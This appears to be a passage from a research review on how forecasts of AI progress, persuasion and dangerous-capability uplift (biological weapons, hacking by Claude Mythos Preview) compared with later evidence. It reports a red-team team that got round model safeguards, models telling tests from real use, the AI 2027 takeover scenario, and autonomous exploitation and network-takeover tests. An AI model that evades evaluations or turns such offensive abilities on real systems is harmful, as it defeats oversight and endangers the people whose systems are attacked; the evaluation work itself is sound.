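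Holding back tasks can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two. If he submits only the first five, the trial measures a 10 per cent time saving, although AI would save him 45 per cent over all ten. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

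Later in 2026 some forecasts of AI's usefulness turned out too low. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

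Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In July, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) had noted that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

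Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to mark, which may exaggerate the improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

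The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts based on such tests are far too high for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in that work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. This does not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because a model that can do only short pieces of real research can still save researchers a great deal of time if it does many of them.

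### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

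The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The overall grade depends on how the results are combined. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected, and this raises both figures. The authors preferred to average by category.

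They also revised two of the figures used for grading. The first was the growth of METR's 80 per cent time horizon (the length of task at which a model should succeed four times in five). It had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but the graph contained an error, and the growth was 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model had actually implied. The second was the estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The authors had set it before METR published its developer trial, and the AI Futures Project later said it was too high. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that this revision, more than slow progress since, accounted for the low grade on that measure.

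If events fall behind a scenario, that also doesn't necessarily mean its authors made a bad forecast. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors had wanted a story as plausible as possible for its level of detail, even if that particular story was unlikely. However, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so the timeline at least can count as a forecast. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved to 2029, and Lifland's to the early 2030s.

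These later dates may have been an overcorrection. In the scenario, AI speeds up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic that October is close to this, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario.

An older forecast instead underestimated progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might match human abilities, and assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 per cent, according to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold gain instead of a less than fourfold one. Cotra based the 30 per cent figure mainly on a study of one fairly easy task, on which most of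 the simple improvements had already been made. She had said she was least sure of this part of her forecast, and she later came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

### Elections and persuasion

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Dozens of countries were about to vote, and AI could produce convincing fake voices and pictures. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

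Studies of the 2024 elections did not show the widespread AI deception that people had feared. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in those elections that the magazine WIRED had collected, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around the major elections.

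These counts are uncertain because Meta had an interest in a low figure and nobody can reliably recognise text written by AI. They also don't measure how many votes the fakes changed. Precautions may have kept the number of fakes down. OpenAI said it had blocked over 250,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But no study has shown that AI decided a national election in 2024, and the known fakes mostly replaced tricks that already worked. Fears that AI would decide elections that year were therefore probably exaggerated.

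AI turned out to be good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a political question by text with either an AI model or a person. The study's 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

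The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Arguments with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to each person's psychology, which was an earlier fear about AI, makes them much more persuasive.

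In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the political questions five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

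A very persuasive model can have little effect on an election if few voters talk to it. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. If a campaign got 1 per cent of voters to have such a conversation and it moved their opinions by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would move by 0.13 points, and by 0.02 once most of the effect had faded. The effect could be larger if many people regularly discussed politics with a chatbot that favoured one side.

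Kokotajlo's own forecasts have also erred in both directions. His 2021 forecast of the next five years proved unusually accurate, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had expected, and that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

### Whether there is a pattern

Kokotajlo's two errors suggest that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects. The other cases only partly fit.

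| What people forecast | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, MATH, MMLU, QuaLITY |
| Usefulness at work | Developers' estimates in 2025; AI 2027's estimate of research speed in 2025 | AI companies' revenue; the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Harm and public reaction | Deception in the 2024 elections; AI propaganda; public concern about technology | The chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons |

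Six of these seven mistaken forecasts of test scores were too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least six of seven would be too low about 6 per cent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The errors are also not independent, since the same new training methods raised scores on several tests at once. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong than about one that was roughly right.

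The evidence that people overestimate AI's effects is even weaker. The AI Digest survey's median forecast of revenue was too low by almost half, but revenue is an imperfect measure of those effects because customers can pay for a tool that helps them less than they think. Some of the cases cited as harm do not measure actual harm. OpenAI raised its risk level as a precaution against risks it could not rule out, so the change is little evidence of any attack. The survey's 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, so their mistakes may not be typical of generals or hospital managers.

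The boldest forecasts are the hardest to grade. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of their experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that such warnings were wildly exaggerated and made AI companies richer and governments more eager to seize the technology. The predictions he objected to in mid-2025 put human-level AI two or three years away at most, and most of those dates have not yet arrived.

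## How estimates of AI help with biological weapons have changed

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon with and without AI, so they have used substitutes, first the history of older weapons programmes, then written attack plans, exam questions for virologists and safe tasks in a real laboratory. Their estimates of how much AI helps have depended heavily on which substitute they used.

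### Know-how that instructions leave out

A Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The staff lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. A person with this knowledge may not realise which of their habits make an experiment work. Teams also develop tacit knowledge together, which is lost when they break up.

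In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had already used the American and Soviet programmes to argue that a government could gather the right information and experts and still fail. Terrorists have had similar trouble. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used sarin, a chemical weapon.

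Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technique after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the prediction about AI repeats the same mistake. A novice cannot tell whether a chatbot's instructions are right, and even correct instructions don't provide hands-on skill or account for the equipment in a particular laboratory. Making an agent is also only an early stage of making a weapon, and each later stage needs other skills. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she added that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve.

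The opposite view is that a chatbot differs from a manual because it can answer questions. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that AI can give more detailed and better tailored information than the protocols already online. If a model can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, it supplies some of what the visiting scientists brought to Stepnogorsk. We can't tell from history how much, because no earlier programme had such a tool. The Stepnogorsk factory also succeeded in the end, so anything that shortens trial and error could matter.

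### Written plans and answers in 2024

The first sizeable experiments measured planning and research on paper. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a role-playing exercise at RAND that used language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

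Four experts scored the plans for biology and four scored them for security, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan with 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. Plans made with AI averaged 3.30 and plans made without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack.

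The exercise had only twelve teams, too few to detect a moderate effect. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 points would be more than a fifth of the internet-only score. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards. A team's membership seemed to affect its score more than access to AI did. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards received the highest score, but its biology score came mainly from reading published research. Fewer experts also marked its plan, using an easier procedure.

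Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, and said they had not measured how far beyond. RAND went further in its press release, stating that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this probably overstated the result, which was about plans. Mouton and colleagues had a stronger argument for low risk in the historical record. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years contained only 36 with biological weapons, about one in 5,800, and those killed 0.25 people on average. However, that record mostly predates chatbots, and many attacks with few deaths provide little evidence about the chance of one that kills a very large number of people.

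The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The experts who used GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written research questions covering different stages of making a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used AI marked the answers out of 10.

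AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not statistically significant. The finding of no significance depended on a correction for testing many measures at once. If researchers test ten measures at the usual 5 per cent level and AI affects none of them, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. The correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each measure, which also makes real effects easier to miss. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone.

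Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction. OpenAI itself wrote that in tests for danger, a missed risk may do far more harm than a false alarm. But even a statistically significant result would have shown only that people wrote better answers. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is rare despite this, OpenAI suspected that the main obstacle was laboratory access or expertise, which the study did not test.

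These results reassured some readers. At the end of the year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not suggest that public chatbots meaningfully raised the risk beyond that from internet access alone. This was a reasonable summary of what studies had detected, but the studies could have missed a moderate effect, and the models they tested were soon out of date. Los Alamos National Laboratory was already working with OpenAI to test models on more than written tasks.

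### Test scores and rising estimates in 2025

Most of the new evidence in 2025 came from tests of the models themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Even experts scored only 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The October update of the safety report cited a study in which AI did better at such troubleshooting than 94 per cent of the experts tested.

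This was evidence that models know more than what is in textbooks, since virologists consider much of the knowledge in the test rare. It did not show that a novice could use that knowledge, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and a beginner may not know what to ask.

Official and company estimates of the risk rose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, said that rapid gains on tests made it harder to rule out large risks from models in the near future. In June, OpenAI said it expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). A month later, OpenAI began applying that level as a precaution.

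Also in June, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing assessments understated the risk. RAND published a version in December, almost two years after its reassuring study, which had different authors, models and methods. Brent and McKelvey thought that counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier created a false sense of security. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who had carried out difficult chemistry for a bomb, and argued that a model can describe in words what such a project needs to succeed. They also held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a difficult virology task.

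The conversations had no comparison group and nobody carried out the guidance in a laboratory, so they show what guidance a model can produce but don't measure uplift. A bomb is also a weak analogy for work with living organisms, which are easy to contaminate and behave differently from one laboratory to the next. The main disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is over whether the missing know-how can be put into words. She accepts that some of it can, but says analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to a list of laboratory tips leave out the part that can't.

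For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had matched a leading team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, the median rose to 1.5 per cent, which adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

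Most of these experts did not think AI would match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 had already done so. The experts had given their 1.5 per cent estimate in answer to a hypothetical question, so it may differ from what they would have estimated after the o3 result. When asked to imagine AI succeeding years earlier than they expected, they may have assumed that it was also advancing quickly in other ways.

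Another of the experts' answers suggests that these figures are rough. When asked to suppose that AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus, they gave a median risk of 1.25 per cent, slightly below their figure for the written test, even though helping people make a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about virology. The gap may be due to chance, but treating either number as precise is hard to defend. The experts also thought that stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would remove most of the added risk, lowering their estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent.

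*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a different method, which starts from what people can do. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also improves attack planning. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 2 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on that assumption as on the assumptions about AI.

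### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

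The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

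Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, much higher than the actual rates. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 5 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one.

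Weaker evidence suggested that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. They used the same model to estimate a 1.32-fold improvement for the sequence of three core tasks, well below the nearly 2.9-fold improvement that would come from multiplying the single-task figure across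 all three.

The trial therefore did not show that AI helped novices finish the work, but it did not rule out a useful amount of help. It does make a very large effect unlikely for these models under these conditions. A rough calculation from the success rates puts the effect of AI between a 10-point drop and a 7-point gain, in percentage points. The bioterrorism calculation assumed a 10-point gain, which is outside that range, but it also assumed harder tasks than those in the trial.

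Both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge can find support in the detailed results. Novices found it fairly easy to grow cells even without AI, though specialists had expected them to find it hard without a teacher. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by copying a demonstration than by reading. By the end, people with AI found it less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

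The trial's results could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which removed obstacles an attacker would face. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and practise using the models. In the AI group, 40 per cent of participants never gave a model an image, although people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

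Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI can do. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 was available. Models have improved so much since then that a null result from mid-2025 is almost no evidence about a model released a year later. The 2024 studies were a poor guide to 2025 for the same reason.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The table uses the median answers from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

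| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. With only 17 virologists, the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but the forecasters as a whole clearly expected more successes with AI than there were. Experts in the institute's earlier study made the opposite error about the virology test, expecting AI to take years longer to reach a score it had already almost reached. The two studies suggest that people underestimated models' knowledge and overestimated how much it would help a beginner.

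Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change was sensible because the trial was inconclusive, the models it used would be old by 2028, and the question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether AI helps novices.

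The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the group without AI. They expected a lower success rate for the AI group in the near future, with median forecasts of 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. A repeat of the same size would probably be too small to reliably distinguish either figure from the success rate without AI.

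### Known and novel weapons

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. The CB-1 judgement is consistent with the trial's results, because the trial used older models and could have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic may also have made the judgement partly as a precaution, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

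Outsiders have limited ways to check such judgements. According to the January 2025 safety report, much of the key evidence about attackers and AI's biological abilities is confidential to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues noted that tests before release may also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

The two thresholds roughly match a distinction experts made at a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists. Some worried mainly that chatbots would give more people access to biological knowledge, and others that specialised design tools would let skilled people do things nobody can do now. The trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence only about the danger from novices, so we can infer little about trained biologists from its low success rates or wide intervals. OpenAI's 2024 study included trained biologists, and they gained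 more from AI than the students did, but unlike the students they used the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse.

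## From test results to real attacks: the dispute over Claude Mythos

Researchers can test hacking more directly than biological weapons, because a model can attack a copy of real software on an isolated computer without harming anyone. But like all capability evaluations, these tests are weak evidence about who will get the model, how much skill they will need and whether the victim's defences will hold. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, governments, banks and security specialists had to judge these questions from a few tests.

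### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They reported that it could also write working exploits, which are tools that use a flaw to do harm, such as taking control of a computer. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The researchers said they had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades.

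Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos so that they could repair their software before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the programme's first partners. Over 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The company was concerned that the model could make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year, according to Fortune (2026).

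Outsiders could check little of this because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which would later let anyone confirm that it had those documents in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a fingerprint proves nothing about what a document contains.

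### From 198 reports to thousands

The claim of thousands of serious flaws was extrapolated from 198 of the model's reports that professional contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and a rating within one level in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were similar, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

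A random sample of 198 would be large enough for this purpose, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, and it did not describe the 198 as a random sample. It also gave no overall rate of false alarms. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that the model's 244-page system card contained neither that rate nor a count of the flaws. The criticism was fair, because Anthropic could have published the rate without revealing any flaw.

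Later checks supported the reported number of flaws better than their reported severity. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme. The November figures come from Anthropic's public tally (2026), which also covers its other models.

| Date | Reports that people had checked | Real flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 198 | no rate given | 89% had the same rating as the model gave |
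| 22 May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| 2 November | 6,376 of any severity | 94.2% | no rate given |

By November, reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 real flaws, including minor ones and some that other people had already reported. In the May check, 1,094 of the 1,587 flaws that proved real were high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third. If the April sample had been typical, the model would have overrated a tenth at most.

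In May Anthropic extrapolated again, this time from a larger sample. It applied the 62.4 per cent rate to all 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software, and projected that nearly 3,900 of them were serious. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* noted that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 possible flaws of all severities.

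The cost of finding a flaw was also easy to misquote. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

### Tests with protections removed

Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the web browser Firefox, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out some protections, including the browser's sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer.

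Anthropic's system card adds that both models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and that almost every successful run by Mythos used the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore do not represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than the older models, and it exploited four different flaws in all.

Mythos also had some success with the protections in place. With help from Anthropic's researchers, it produced a web page that could take over the operating system of a visitor's computer. On the Linux operating system, it could gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. But it could not break into Linux from outside, even after several thousand scans. An outside tester also found that it could not discover a new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. These cases were hand-picked,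 so they cannot show how often good protections would stop the model.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports testing whether Mythos could take over an entire simulated company network. The attack requires 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

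The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software. The test did not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Alarms could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack. The chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.95³², or 19 per cent, which would cut a success rate of 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. However, a criminal who attacked a hundred such companies would still expect to take over about six.

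AISI's result could also be too low, because the model was still improving when its attempts reached the computing limit. In mid-May a newer version completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated industrial site that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

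### From a flaw to an exploit

Many flaws are of limited use to an attacker, so the number of flaws is much higher than the number of ways to break in. The OpenBSD flaw could let an attacker crash a computer but not control it, and Anthropic thought that a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit.

Yet Mythos seemed to have improved most at exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Known flaws make an easier test because the model's training data may include what people have published about them. Carlini and colleagues saw the model refer to published instructions in a few cases.

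On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reported better measurements from two new academic benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos took full control of V8 with 21 of the flaws, which is roughly like controlling one browser tab. The only other model to take full control did so with two flaws, using a private set-up.

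ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software, and its standard version turns off the security protections. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos exploited 157 as intended and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench verified Anthropic's results on its test. Both tests gave the model a known flaw, so they measured only its ability to exploit flaws, not to find them.

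### From experts to novices

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a computer remotely and woke the next morning to a complete, working exploit. They did not say how many engineers tried, how often the model failed, or what the same people could have done with an older model.

Unlike most novices, these engineers worked at the company that made the model, alongside specialists who had built tools for this kind of search. Anthropic's account shows that some people without security training can use the model to get an exploit. It does not measure uplift, because Anthropic reported no trial comparable to the randomised one in biology.

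In a Reuters report by AJ Vicens on 20 May, early users gave mixed evidence on how much expertise Mythos requires. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, said that getting the most from the model took a lot of computing power and a rigorous harness, the software that directs a model's work. He compared an unprepared organisation to a cyclist in a Formula One car. Another researcher said that Mythos found more flaws from vaguer instructions than earlier models did. Both could be right if Mythos makes simple attacks easier for beginners while the hardest ones still need an expert. Even if getting the most from Mythos takes an expert, a criminal gang that already has one would benefit.

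### The sceptics' tests

The most widely quoted challenge came from the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, on the pieces of code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully identified the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another classified that code as robust.

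After publication, a reader reported that one of these models still flagged a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six of the models on the repaired code three times each. Only one was right every time, and 12 of the 18 runs produced false alarms.

The false alarms greatly weaken the original result. If a program has 1,000 functions and one is flawed, a model that flags the flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would produce 667 warnings, of which one is real. Further checks could remove many of the false warnings, and Fort argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. He had not tested whether the cheaper models could build exploits. He accepted that Mythos was almost certainly very capable, and objected only to the impression that nothing else could do similar work.

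In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), another security company, Semgrep, removed most of the help and gave three leading models and two open-weight ones the whole file containing each flaw. None of the models found either flaw without extremely revealing hints.

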